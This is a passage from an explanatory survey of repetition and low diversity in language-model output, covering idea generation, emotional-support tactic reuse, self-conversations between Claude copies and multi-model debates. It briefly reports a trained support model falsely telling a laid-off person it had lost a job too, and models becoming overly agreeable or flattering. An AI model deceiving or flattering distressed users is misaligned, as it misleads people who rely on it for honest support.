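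An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was at least 0.8. By this standard, 13.8% of the ideas from the plain request were duplicates, and 11.7% of those from drafting and revising. The researchers used these rates to estimate how many ideas each method could ever produce, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond from how often they catch the same fish twice. If a pool contains T equally likely ideas, then N random draws should yield

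U = T · (1 − e^(−N/T))

different ones. This is nearly the same as the saturation formula given earlier for categories.

With drafting and revising, N is about 1,200 and U is 88.3% of that, or 1,060. A pool of 3,000 ideas would yield only 989 different ones, so T must be larger. At T = 4,720 the formula gives 1,060, which agrees with the published estimate of about 4,700. For the plain request, U is 1,034 and T is about 3,900. The published estimate is lower, at 3,700, perhaps because the sessions varied in length.

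Both estimates assume that ideas are drawn at random and are all equally likely, and neither is true here. GPT-4's earlier ideas were in its context. If it avoided repeating them, duplicates were rarer than chance would produce, which pushes the estimates up. Some ideas also come up much more often than others, which produces extra duplicates and pushes the estimates down.

The estimates also depend on the similarity threshold for counting two ideas as duplicates. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion had a similarity of 0.74, so they counted as two ideas, although the researchers describe them as almost identical. If a stricter standard had raised the duplicate rate to 25%, the estimated pool would have shrunk to about 2,000 ideas. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing the two prompts than for counting the ideas GPT-4 could produce.

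The researchers attribute the fading advantage at 750 ideas to a shortage of unused ideas, but their own estimates imply that most were still unused. By the formula, 750 draws leave 85% of a pool of 4,700 ideas unused, or 82% of a pool of 3,700. Something else probably weakened the procedure. At 40 to 80 words per idea, the history by then held 30,000 to 60,000 words of earlier products, and the instruction to be bold and different may have had less influence among so much text.

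### Asking until the first failure

In *AidanBench* (McLaughlin, Uppuluri and colleagues, 2024), a model repeatedly answers an open-ended question, such as how to solve traffic in Los Angeles, while avoiding its previous answers. The test on that question ends when an answer is incoherent or too similar to an earlier one.

Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, adapted the method to science. Their benchmark, SciAidanBench, has 155 questions by researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, including a request for an experiment to detect a new force of nature. Each new answer r goes through three checks against the set R of earlier ones:

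- Difference in embedding: 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between r and any answer in R.
- Difference in concept: 1 minus the highest similarity that a judge model, o1-mini, finds between r and any answer in R.
- Coherence: the judge's rating of r from 0 to 100.

The run stops when novelty falls below 0.15 or coherence below 15. The score is the average number of valid answers per question and has no upper limit. The table gives approximate scores for some of the models, the newest of which date from 2025.

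| Model | Valid answers per question |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 |
| o3 | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 32–36 |

The two Claude rows compare the same model with and without reasoning before each answer. Mathur and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model discard repetitive or incoherent ideas before it replies. The benefit levelled off, since o3 scored about the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

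GPT-4o scored 11 but may have had more ideas than that, because one bad answer ends the run even if the next would have been new. A model could also score 11, or even 36, without its ideas becoming scarcer. Suppose it has the same chance h of failing at every answer, however long the conversation. It will then give (1−h)/h valid answers on average, so a score of 11 corresponds to a failure rate of 8.3%, and a score of 36 to 2.7%.

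Chance would also spread the results widely. A model with a constant 2.7% chance of failing on each answer would fail within its first five answers on about 13% of questions and reach 100 valid answers on about 6%. Mathur and colleagues interpret the spread among strong models as bursts of creativity on certain questions, but some of it would occur even if every question were equally hard. To find out whether ideas become scarcer, researchers would need to measure the failure rate at each turn and continue past the first failure.

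A model should eventually run out of new answers to some questions, such as what causes peak broadening in X-ray diffraction, because only a limited number are correct. A request to explain dark matter has no such limit.

### Running out of ideas and being held by early ones

A session can become repetitive because the model has run out of ideas, or because its early ideas keep later ones in the same area. A fresh chat helps in the second case, but a model that has run out will mostly produce the same ideas again.

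Rising similarity within a session isn't enough to distinguish these cases, because similarity also rises when the draws are independent, as in the saturation example. With a pool of 4,700 equally likely ideas, the 1,200th draw would have a more than one-in-five chance of repeating an earlier one.

Comparing two sessions would be more informative. Suppose each produces 1,000 different ideas and 200 appear in both. The second session then contains a fifth of the first session's ideas, which suggests that its 1,000 ideas are about a fifth of all the ideas the model can produce, a pool of about 5,000. If the duplicates within each session suggest a pool of only 2,000, each session has been drawing on just part of the full pool. The sessions would need identical prompts, so that only their own earlier ideas could have made them draw on different parts.

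Existing results come close to this test. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* found little overlap between ideas from different prompts, but it compared only the first 50 from each, and the low overlap could be due to the prompts. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled GPT-4o's ideas from many sessions and measured the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the nearest one in the pool. The average fell from 0.546 with 100 ideas in the pool to 0.478 with 1,000 and was still falling, so GPT-4o had not run out of new ideas by then, at least across sessions. The student idea that was hardest to match was still 0.711 from the nearest idea in the pool.

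Results from SciAidanBench suggest that a run can end while good answers to the question remain. When Mathur and colleagues had five of the strongest models take turns adding to one list, each seeing all the earlier answers, the group produced more valid answers than any single model. But a group with one model from each of five companies did worse than the best single model, so the benefit depended on which models took part.

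Geng and colleagues found a way to reach ideas that a long list misses. In their method, the model first names the decisions that shape a response, such as a story's setting and main character. It lists options for the first decision, and a random number generator picks one. For each later decision, the model lists options that fit the choices already made, and the generator picks again. Ten options for each of four decisions allow 10,000 different plans, although no list has more than ten entries. If the first draw sets the story in ancient Rome, later lists can include gladiators and senate conspiracies, which might never appear in a general list of plots.

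When Claude Opus 4.8 answered open-ended chat requests, about 55 responses produced this way had the same Vendi Score as 256 from ordinary lists, counting only responses of adequate quality. A person could use the same method in an ordinary chat by rolling a die.

New material from people also makes the ideas more varied. When Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problems that the students' ideas addressed and asked for different solutions, the mean pairwise distance between ideas rose from 0.679 to 0.739. Randomly chosen design constraints, such as a product that folds flat enough for an envelope, raised it to 0.735. Adding Shakespeare sonnets to the prompt raised it only to 0.686.

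## Repeated moves in emotional-support conversations

Someone who is upset rarely asks for a different kind of response, as they might when brainstorming, so the conversation history contains no cue for the model to change its approach. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Hongli Zhan and colleagues measured how often supporters make the same discourse move, such as validating a feeling, in consecutive replies. Models repeated a move in the next reply at a rate of 0.50 to 0.56, compared with 0.27 for human supporters.

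### Ten supportive tactics

The study's list of ten moves, or tactics, comes from *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). The examples in the table are invented replies to someone who has just lost a job.

| Tactic | Example | Tagger's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | "Anyone would be shaken by this." | 0.82 |
| Paraphrasing | "It sounds like the email caught you off guard." | 0.76 |
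| Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry." | 0.79 |
| Empowerment | "You're going to get through this." | 0.79 |
| Reappraisal | "They cut the budget. It wasn't your work." | 0.59 |
| Self-disclosure | "I lost my job last year too." | 0.78 |
| Advice | "Take a week off before you apply anywhere." | 0.87 |
| Information | "Many laid-off workers can claim benefits." | 0.76 |
| Assistance | "I can look over your résumé." | 0.85 |
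| Questioning | "What worries you most?" | 0.94 |

Zhan and colleagues labelled whole conversations by splitting each reply into sentences and running ten taggers on every sentence. Each tagger is a version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B that checks for one tactic, so a sentence can receive several labels or none. They trained the taggers on sentences labelled by an annotator with a doctoral background in psychology. The table gives the taggers' F1 scores on 360 other sentences. A perfect tagger scores 1, and the score falls when a tagger misses a tactic or marks one that isn't there.

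GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 wrote 80% of the taggers' training sentences, so the taggers may be worse at recognising tactics in people's more casual messages. In one published example, a human supporter offers to come over, watch TV and drink wine with the other person. The taggers found no tactic in this message, although it clearly offers assistance. Misses like this lower the measured human reuse rate, because a tactic counts as reused only if the taggers detect it in both replies.

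### How often a tactic recurs

The reuse rate, which the study calls tactic stickiness, is

P( tactic in reply t | tactic in reply t−1 ).

In an invented exchange, a parent talks about a new work schedule, then about a fear of looking lazy, then about tension at home. The supporter first paraphrases and validates: "It sounds like the new schedule is wearing you out. Anyone would struggle with that." In the second reply, the supporter paraphrases and validates again, then gives advice: "So you're worried your manager will think less of you. That fear makes complete sense. Could you ask for Fridays at home?" In the third, the supporter paraphrases and asks a question: "You feel pulled in two directions. What would help most tonight?"

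Both tactics in the first reply recur in the second. Only one of the second reply's three tactics, paraphrasing, recurs in the third. That makes three recurrences out of a possible five, a reuse rate of 0.60.

Measures of wording do not detect this repetition. The first two replies share only the words "you" and "that", which gives them a ROUGE-L score of 0.11. Embeddings also reflect the change of subject from the schedule to the manager, although the supporter does much the same thing in both replies.

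The range of 0.50 to 0.56 covers models that acted as supporters in real emotional-support conversations. The human figure comes from 50 conversations in Lend an Ear, a dataset introduced in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025). The supporters in those conversations were people recruited online, but a model played the person in distress. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) describes Lend an Ear as a role-playing game for practising empathic support.

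These supporters are not a standard for good support. A model rated every reply for empathy, and theirs averaged 2.90 out of 5, lower than the average for any model in the study. One supporter responded to the story of a missed promotion with three replies in a row that only asked questions, which is a reuse rate of 1.

### Repetitive from the first reply

A single reuse rate for all pairs of replies can't show whether reuse grows between early and late turns. Reuse may have little room to grow, because models already rely on a few tactics in their first reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B each write a single reply to 1,000 Reddit posts by people seeking support. GPT-4o paraphrased in 99% of its replies and validated in 96%. A model with these habits would validate in both replies of almost every consecutive pair, even if its earlier replies didn't influence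 later ones.

The order of the tactics was also predictable. Most replies began by paraphrasing and validating, then gave advice or information, then alternated between reassurance and more advice. A template of this kind, developed on replies from three older models, matched 60% to 83% of the new replies, depending on the model, but only 6% of highly rated human comments on the same posts. In the earlier set, raters found the models' replies more empathic than replies written by people with a background in psychology. But raters who see one reply at a time can't notice that the replies share a template.

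*HEART* (2026) found a similar reliance on a few moves in newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. People and models each wrote the next reply in the same 300 support conversations. The gap between the most and least used of 15 support strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 points for the four model families compared. Each model wrote only one reply per conversation, so this is also evidence of similarity across conversations.

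The number of tactics in each reply also affects the reuse rate. If a supporter picks k of the ten tactics at random for every reply, each tactic from the previous reply has a k/10 chance of appearing again. Human supporters in Lend an Ear used 1.97 tactics per reply, so their expected reuse rate was 0.20, and their measured rate was 0.27. In the same conversations, two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, used 4.49 and 4.65 tactics per reply. Their expected rates were 0.45 and 0.47, and their measured rates were 0.51 and 0.57.

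By this rough estimate, most of the gap arises because the models used more than twice as many tactics per reply. Their replies were also more than three times as long. The person seeking support still receives validation repeatedly, but the reuse rate alone is not evidence that one reply causes the repetition in the next.

### Rewarding a change of tactic

To make models vary their tactics, Zhan and colleagues developed MINT, short for Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training. It applies reinforcement learning to the two Qwen3 models, using real chats in which people sought emotional support from a model. Each training step works as follows:

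1. The model reads a conversation up to the user's latest message and writes eight candidate replies.
2. A reward model called PsychoCounsel gives each candidate a quality score, Q. It learned from more than 36,000 pairs of counselling replies, ranked according to principles that experts had designed.
3. The taggers work out how each candidate divides its effort among the ten tactics, and do the same for the supporter's previous reply.
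4. A novelty score, D, measures how far the two mixtures differ.
5. The program rescales Q and D so that the lowest of the eight candidates gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then adds them. It reduces the total for replies longer than 200 tokens.
6. The update makes candidates with above-average totals more likely and the others less likely.

If q is the share of each tactic in the candidate and p its share in the previous reply, the novelty score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

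D = Σ q ln(q/p).

If the previous reply was 45% paraphrasing, 45% validation and 10% questioning, a candidate with the same mixture scores 0. A candidate with 10% paraphrasing, 10% validation and 80% questioning scores 1.36.

The comparison covers only the previous reply, so a model could get a high novelty score by alternating between validation and questions for the whole conversation, like the A, B, A, B example in the discussion of measurement. Rescaling also gives the most novel of the eight candidates the full bonus even if all eight are nearly the same.

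The researchers compared MINT with several alternatives. The simplest were prompts. In one, they listed the ten tactics, told the model which ones had appeared in earlier replies and asked it to prefer the others. They also trained one version on the quality score alone and another with an added bonus for keeping the choice of each token open. A further version was rewarded for using varied tactics within a reply instead of for changing tactics from the previous reply. The table shows results on Lend an Ear, with the smaller model first in each pair.

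| Supporter | Empathy (1 to 5) | Tactics per reply | Reuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.90 | 1.97 | 0.27 |
| Original models | 3.60, 3.75 | 4.49, 4.65 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Prompt with tactics and history | 3.89, 3.78 | 3.63, 4.54 | 0.40, 0.40 |
| Quality reward only | 4.42, 4.62 | 6.43, 6.58 | 0.65, 0.67 |
| Quality and token variety | 4.38, 4.58 | 5.85, 5.57 | 0.63, 0.57 |
| Quality and variety within a reply | 3.56, 3.49 | 8.57, 8.83 | 0.86, 0.86 |
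| MINT | 4.54, 4.67 | 5.04, 4.67 | 0.51, 0.42 |

MINT raised empathy by an average of 25.3% over the original models. Most of that gain came from the quality reward, since training on quality alone reached nearly the same scores. The novelty reward reduced repetition, whereas training on quality alone increased it, probably because the replies became longer and contained more tactics.

In the 4-billion-parameter model, MINT reduced the reuse rate by 26.3% from its original level. The number of tactics per reply hardly changed, so the model must have chosen different ones. In the smaller model, the reuse rate was the same after training as before. The prompt with tactics and history required no training and did at least as well as MINT on repetition in both models, but it improved empathy much less.

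Rewarding the models for variety within a reply backfired, because they used almost every tactic each time and so repeated nearly all of them from one reply to the next. They also began to talk about themselves. The larger model's score for shifting the focus to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### When repeating a move is the right response

A person in the first days of grief may want a supporter who only listens, but MINT rewards a model for switching to a different tactic. In *Towards Emotionally-Intelligent AI Systems*, a dissertation that includes the MINT study, Zhan (2026) acknowledges that variety is probably a proxy for something more structured. Good supporters may follow an order that suits the situation, such as listening before advising, without trying to be varied for the sake of it.

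In other situations, repeating a move doesn't help. *HEART* included 20 conversations in which the person seeking support was angry, sceptical or resistant. Models tended to keep offering the reassurance and solutions that had worked in other conversations, while people more often acknowledged the tension or set a boundary. A reward for novelty might discourage a model from offering reassurance a fourth time, but it wouldn't help the model recognise that the person is angry.

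The evidence that users mind the repetition is weak. Zhan and colleagues had user ratings for 69 conversations with a model. Higher reuse was associated with less willingness to use the system again (correlation −0.29, p = 0.017). Correlations with three other ratings, such as how engaged the user felt, were also negative but not significant. The first result would no longer be significant at the 5% level after correcting for testing four ratings.

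A model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned the empathy scores. Its ratings agreed with the median expert rating about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but agreement was much weaker on whether a reply dismissed the person's feelings. Expert ratings may also differ from the experience of the person seeking help. In another dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that support seekers' ratings matched untrained raters' ratings better than experts' ratings on six of nine questions.

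The judge's instructions also recommend open questions and warn against unsolicited advice. The larger MINT model averaged 4.86 out of 5 for encouraging the person to say more, so it must have done this in nearly every reply. A model can therefore score well on empathy by repeating a move that the instructions favour.

Zhan suggests that the narrow range of tactics may come from training on the ratings of untrained people, who consistently reward reassurance and generic advice. If so, MINT doesn't address the cause, and better ratings earlier in training would be a more lasting fix. Zhan also warns in the dissertation that validation can turn into flattery when someone is justifying harmful behaviour, a problem that varying the tactics doesn't solve.

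The largest gap in the evidence is that the models in the Lend an Ear test never read their own earlier replies. The distressed character's messages were written in response to a human supporter and would have made no sense after a model's reply, so the researchers kept the human replies in the history and had the model write only the next one. In their published examples, they also calculate reuse against the human's previous reply. If the human has just asked a question, the model scores 1 for asking another and 0 for offering only advice. The drop from 0.57 to 0.42 seems to show that the larger model became less likely to repeat a move that a person had just made, but it is unknown whether it would also become less likely to repeat its own moves.

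Transcripts on the project's website suggest that it might not. In a conversation about feeling detached, three MINT replies in a row begin with "Your words feel heavy". In another, MINT adds a new tactic by falsely telling someone who has lost a job that it went through a similar loss a few years ago.

Both trained models are also very small. Larger models may vary their tactics well enough when instructed to, without special training, but the researchers didn't test this. They also didn't test live conversations, which would require people to share distressing experiences with an experimental system. They want safeguards in place first, such as access to human support and a way to stop at any time.

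## Twenty-turn debates between two models

In the support tests, the models never read their own earlier replies, whereas two models talking to each other read almost only model-written text. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described conversations between two copies of the model that moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to emojis and blank space. In June 2026, Ko and Geiping measured debates between models turn by turn. Vocabulary shrank and consecutive turns shared more wording, but the turns did not clearly become more similar in meaning.

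### Claude talking to itself

Anthropic connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them a minimal instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, emojis or empty lines in place of ordinary sentences.

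The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations that Anthropic analysed, an average of 96 times each, or about three times per turn. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them, an average of 54 times. A few extreme cases raise some of the other averages. For example, the spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but 2,725 of the roughly 3,000 uses were in one conversation.

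In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish, who ran these experiments at Anthropic, recalls being struck that every conversation seemed to follow a very similar pattern. He is describing low diversity across conversations. The word counts cover whole conversations, so they don't show how variety within a conversation changed from turn to turn. Ko and Geiping overstate the result when they write that more than 90% of the conversations went through the whole progression. In the system card, that figure applies only to the philosophical opening.

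When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation at any point, they ended it after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had usually not reached the spiritual stage. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a task or role and an auditor led the conversation, about 13% of interactions also reached that stage within 50 turns. One of these interactions began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended with a few Buddhist terms on separate lines.

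Later models ended their conversations differently. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. The table lists the endings for which Anthropic reported figures.

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Ecstatic affirmations, infinity symbols and emojis | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchange of single emojis | 66% |
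| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchange of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The ecstatic ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those with Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The newer models still tended to finish by repeating themselves. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and then kept exchanging handshake emojis and more goodbyes. Their output became less varied by almost any measure.

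Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and its *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on these self-conversations in their tables of contents.

### Attractors in debates

In physics and mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points. For example, a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Ko and Geiping use the term for a stable set of behaviours that a model's conversations settle into, whatever the topic.

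The debates covered 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms, the death penalty and Pokémon GO, and used seven models from six companies. Each debate began with a neutral statement about the topic and normally ran for 20 turns. One model was told to support a position and the other to oppose it, with matching reasons. The debaters were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). Because of its cost, Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in self-play, for ten turns.

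The researchers compared where the debates ended, using embeddings from which they had subtracted the topic averages. For each model A, they calculated

score(A) = average squared distance between A's endings and the nearest other model's endings / average squared distance of A's endings from their own centre.

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign that a model's endings are separate from those of its nearest neighbour. But no model could have scored below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points equals the spread of the first group around its centre plus the average squared distance of the second group's points from that same centre. The formula therefore simplifies to

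score(A) = 1 + average squared distance of the other model's endings from A's centre / spread of A's endings.

Four of the eight models score below 2, which is the score two models with identical sets of endings would get. This doesn't prove that their endings overlap with those of their nearest neighbour, which is Gemini Flash in all four cases. Gemini Flash's endings are tightly grouped, so they may lie near the middle of another model's much wider group and still differ from the endings in it.

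The silhouette score is better evidence. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items lie closer to others with the same label than to those with different labels. In a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, the endings scored 0.066 when labelled by model. That grouping is weak, but a test with 1,000 random reshuffles of the labels showed that it was unlikely to be due to chance. The endings scored −0.032 when labelled by topic, but that score is not very informative because the researchers had already subtracted the topic averages.

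Ko and Geiping replaced the supporter and opposer with two neutral discussants, and the models still moved to different regions, so the opposing roles did not create the differences. They also repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws in sampling. The debates ended in similar regions, so a single unusual series of draws is an unlikely explanation.

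Neither check shows that a conversation would return to its usual ending after a disturbance. A model with a fixed style would also move away from the common opening statement as soon as it began to write, and it would end in its own region every time. To distinguish a pull toward that ending from a fixed style, researchers could begin a debate with ten turns in another model's style and then let two copies of the model continue it.

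Ko and Geiping also compared how far apart a model's debates on the 20 topics were at the first turn and at the end. The spread fell for three of the eight models, by about 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5. It rose for the other five, by about 31% for GPT-4.1 nano and about 50% each for Grok 4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron, and it more than doubled for Claude Opus over its ten turns. The starting value is identical for six of the models, so it was probably measured on the opening statement they shared, not on their first replies.

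### Vocabulary shrinks, but meaning does not converge

Word entropy fell steadily as the debates went on, while the ROUGE-L score between consecutive turns, which measures shared word sequences, generally rose. Two 100-word replies with a score of 0.75 share 75 words in the same order. Scores levelled off between 0.67 and 0.85 in the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, and rose from about 0.13 to about 0.2 in Grok and Claude.

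As the debates went on, the models used a smaller vocabulary and repeated more of their wording, but their turns did not become more similar in meaning. Ko and Geiping measured this by comparing the embeddings of each model's consecutive turns, and those of the two partners at the same turn. The similarity stayed flat in several cases and fell in some. The debates also kept moving away from their starting topic.

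The ideas may not have stayed as varied as the embeddings suggest. Replies about school uniforms are similar from the start, so their similarity has less room to rise. A debate can also move away from its topic without producing new ideas. In one of the published debates, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite stopped arguing about uniforms and began praising each other's thoughtfulness in almost the same words each time.

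The word measure also has a weakness, because entropy tends to fall when replies get shorter and Ko and Geiping describe no correction for length. In a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, late messages included "Stillness shared" and "Here", which are too short to contain many different words. Those messages resemble the endings of the Opus 4 conversations, although Anthropic's test found no ecstatic endings in the 4.5 generation.

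The researchers also used a judge model, GPT-OSS-20B, to divide each reply among eight argumentative moves, such as rebuttal, concession and elaboration. The variety of moves in the first three and last three turns can be measured by the effective number of moves, exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each move's published share.

| Model | Early moves | Late moves | Most common late move |
|---|---|---|---|
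| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 | Comments on the conversation itself (48%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.3 | 3.1 | Social phrases with no argument (51%) |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 5.7 | 4.1 | Social phrases with no argument (43%) |
| Grok 4.1 | 6.0 | 5.3 | Elaboration (44%) |
| Nemotron | 4.8 | 4.0 | Elaboration (44%) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | Elaboration (40%) |

By this calculation, all six models used fewer kinds of move as the debates went on. The change was largest in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, where a single move came to make up about half of what each model wrote. The shares are averages over many debates, so part of the fall could come from debates becoming more like each other rather than from each debate becoming less varied. But if one move makes up half of late turns on average, many individual debates must rely on it heavily.

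This kind of narrowing resembles what happened in emotional support conversations, where the same tactics recurred even as the content changed. Its form also varied by model. Near the end of a debate about phones in schools, GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing one paragraph about responsible citizenship. Nemotron repeated slogans word for word.

### How one model changes another

When two different models debated, each usually ended closer to its partner's style than it did in self-play. Across 17 pairings, the two models' endings were on average 23.6% closer together than the same models' endings in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended no closer.

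To find out which partner had moved, Ko and Geiping compared three endings on the same topic: model A's ending in self-play (a), model B's in self-play (b), and A's ending when it debated B (m). The pull on A is

(m − a) · (b − a) / |b − a|²,

where the dot multiplies the two embeddings' matching entries and adds the results. The pull is 0 if A ended as usual and 1 if it moved the full distance in B's direction. The average was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku. In all the pairings that included Haiku, its partner moved further than Haiku did, though against Qwen the difference was too small to rule out chance.

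These averages probably overstate the partner's influence. Every ending has some accidental features, such as an unusual example or turn of phrase. Neither m nor b will share the accidental features of a, so m will look closer to b even if the partner had no effect. The bias is largest for models whose endings vary most from one run to the next.

Changes in specific habits are more convincing. Claude Haiku often commented on the debate itself, and its partners did so more often than in self-play, by an average of 15 percentage points. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku remarked that the two sides had stopped testing each other's views and were just reinforcing a consensus. Gemini Flash Lite praised this remark and began to analyse the conversation too. Haiku's partners also used more bold text and more phrases about ending the conversation. Other models could influence their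 partners' habits too, as when Qwen made Gemini more appreciative.

A different partner therefore changes what a model repeats, and sometimes how agreeable it becomes. On a scale from −1 to 1, Grok's partners scored 0.28 lower for agreement than in self-play, and they used fewer purely social phrases. But a conversation between two different models may not combine their styles, since one may take on much of the other's.

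### Loops without a conversation history

The models in these debates had been trained to chat, but *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (December 2025) used two base models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, without instructions. Each model read only the other's latest text and added up to 50 tokens. The researchers ran 50 conversations of 25 turns each, counting a contribution from both models as one turn. Each conversation began with a sentence from a novel, a news story, a scientific paper or another source.

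Thirty-five of the 50 conversations fell into a repetitive loop, as judged by manual inspection. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved to coffee shops, and then became a list of local places the speaker liked to visit, such as the grocery store, the pharmacy and the post office. The other 15 avoided loops, though some jumped to unrelated material such as computer code.

A long history can't have caused these loops, because neither model received one. A single repetitive passage of 50 tokens was enough to make the other model continue the repetition. Base models are especially prone to this, since they continue the text they are given and have no training in answering a partner. Loops can therefore arise without preference tuning, but the 70% rate is weak evidence of how often chat models with access to a full conversation would loop.

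A simpler experiment also had no second model. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase a sentence, then rephrase its own output, and so on for 50 rounds. They tested GPT-4o mini and three smaller models on 150 opening sentences from each of three collections. Each request contained only the latest sentence, not the earlier versions.

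With greedy decoding, most chains soon began repeating one sentence or cycling through a few. Qwen2.5-7B kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a sentence about a story that commences with a prologue and one about a narrative that begins with a prologue.

The reason is simple when the output depends only on the current sentence. If f is the model's rule for rephrasing, then

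s(t+1) = f( s(t) ).

Once a sentence appears a second time, everything after it repeats too. Real systems can vary slightly even with greedy decoding, but this rarely changes the pattern.

Sampling replaces the fixed rule with probabilities, so a repeated sentence can be followed by a new one. If a chain has a 10% chance of leaving a pair of paraphrases at each round, it will stay for ten rounds on average and may later return. In the experiments, sampling produced many more distinct sentences, and some chains had no exact repetition in 50 rounds. Higher temperatures tended to delay cycles further. Switching between two differently worded instructions also increased the number of distinct sentences, though some sentences still recurred.

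Longer opening sentences usually produced more distinct versions. The pattern was clearest with GPT-4o mini on sentences from book summaries, where the correlation between length and number of distinct versions was 0.64 with sampling. Each version must keep the original meaning, and a five-word sentence has few places to change without altering it. A cycle in this experiment may therefore mean only that the model has found the few natural ways to express a short sentence.

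In a chat, the history grows with every message, so the model never receives the same input twice. Even with greedy decoding, one repeated reply doesn't guarantee another. The history can help a model detect a loop, but repeated text in the history can also strengthen the loop by making further repetition more likely.

### Why conversations between models might narrow

One explanation is that each model amplifies a small tendency in the other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) compares the Claude conversations with AI systems that copy an image repeatedly until a slight bias turns it into a caricature. If every reply made a tendency 10% stronger, the tendency would be about twice as strong after 7 turns and 17 times as strong after 30. This fits the finding that Claude rarely reached the spiritual stage when it could leave after about seven turns. It also fits the variety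 of endings, since each model would amplify whatever it favoured at the start.

After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked the models how strongly they agreed with statements about the topic. When two copies of a model debated without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of that model instead of becoming steadily more extreme. If amplification causes the narrowing, it seems to affect style more than opinions.

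Agreeableness may also make the debates less varied. Preference tuning often makes models too willing to agree, and two models that agree readily soon have nothing left to dispute. Average agreement in Ko and Geiping's debates rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones, while rebuttals fell from 16% to 6% of the argumentative moves. The models that agreed most also repeated each other's wording most. GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Nemotron had average agreement scores between 0.70 and 0.88, and their model families had the highest word overlap. Claude Haiku and Grok scored 0.36 and 0.19, and overlap in their families stayed near 0.2.

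That comparison covers only five model families, and repetition could be causing the apparent agreement, because a reply that repeats the previous one will look like agreement. Agreeableness also can't explain the loops between base models, which had no preference tuning. It may explain the thanks and praise, while repetition may have a more general cause.

Ko and Geiping also discuss persona drift, in which a model gradually departs from the character its developer trained, a helpful assistant to a person. With no person in the conversation, training gives the model less guidance, and it may fall back on other patterns it has learned. Ko and Geiping cite earlier work in which Llama 2 drifted noticeably within eight rounds of talking to itself. Claude's spiritual language looks like persona drift, but GPT-4o mini's late turns do not, since thanking a partner and validating every point are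 typical of an assistant. Drift also explains a change of style better than a loss of variety, because a model could leave its usual character and become more inventive.

The lack of new material may matter as much as any of these tendencies. Anthropic observed that copies of Claude sometimes invented a small task for themselves, but the structure it provided faded within a few turns. In another test, a user sent Mythos Preview only the word "hi", over and over, which gave the model nothing to amplify or agree with. After about seven confused replies, the model typically began a story, a series of fun facts or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Eventually the replies shrank to one or two emojis, or to "hi".

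## A thousand rounds of models talking among themselves

If conversations between models narrow because nothing new enters them, the narrowing should be clearest in very long ones. Kong and colleagues let groups of three models talk for 1,000 rounds, which produced about 6,900 messages per run. Each conversation soon stopped moving further in meaning from its starting point, and its range of topics shrank. The researchers tried 13 kinds of change to the set-up, and none reliably made the conversations more varied while keeping them coherent.

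### Three copies and no topic

Each run used three copies of one model. The prompt gave each copy a name and continued, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." It then invited the model to take any action it wanted, and ended by listing the other two copies. The copies were given no task or topic.

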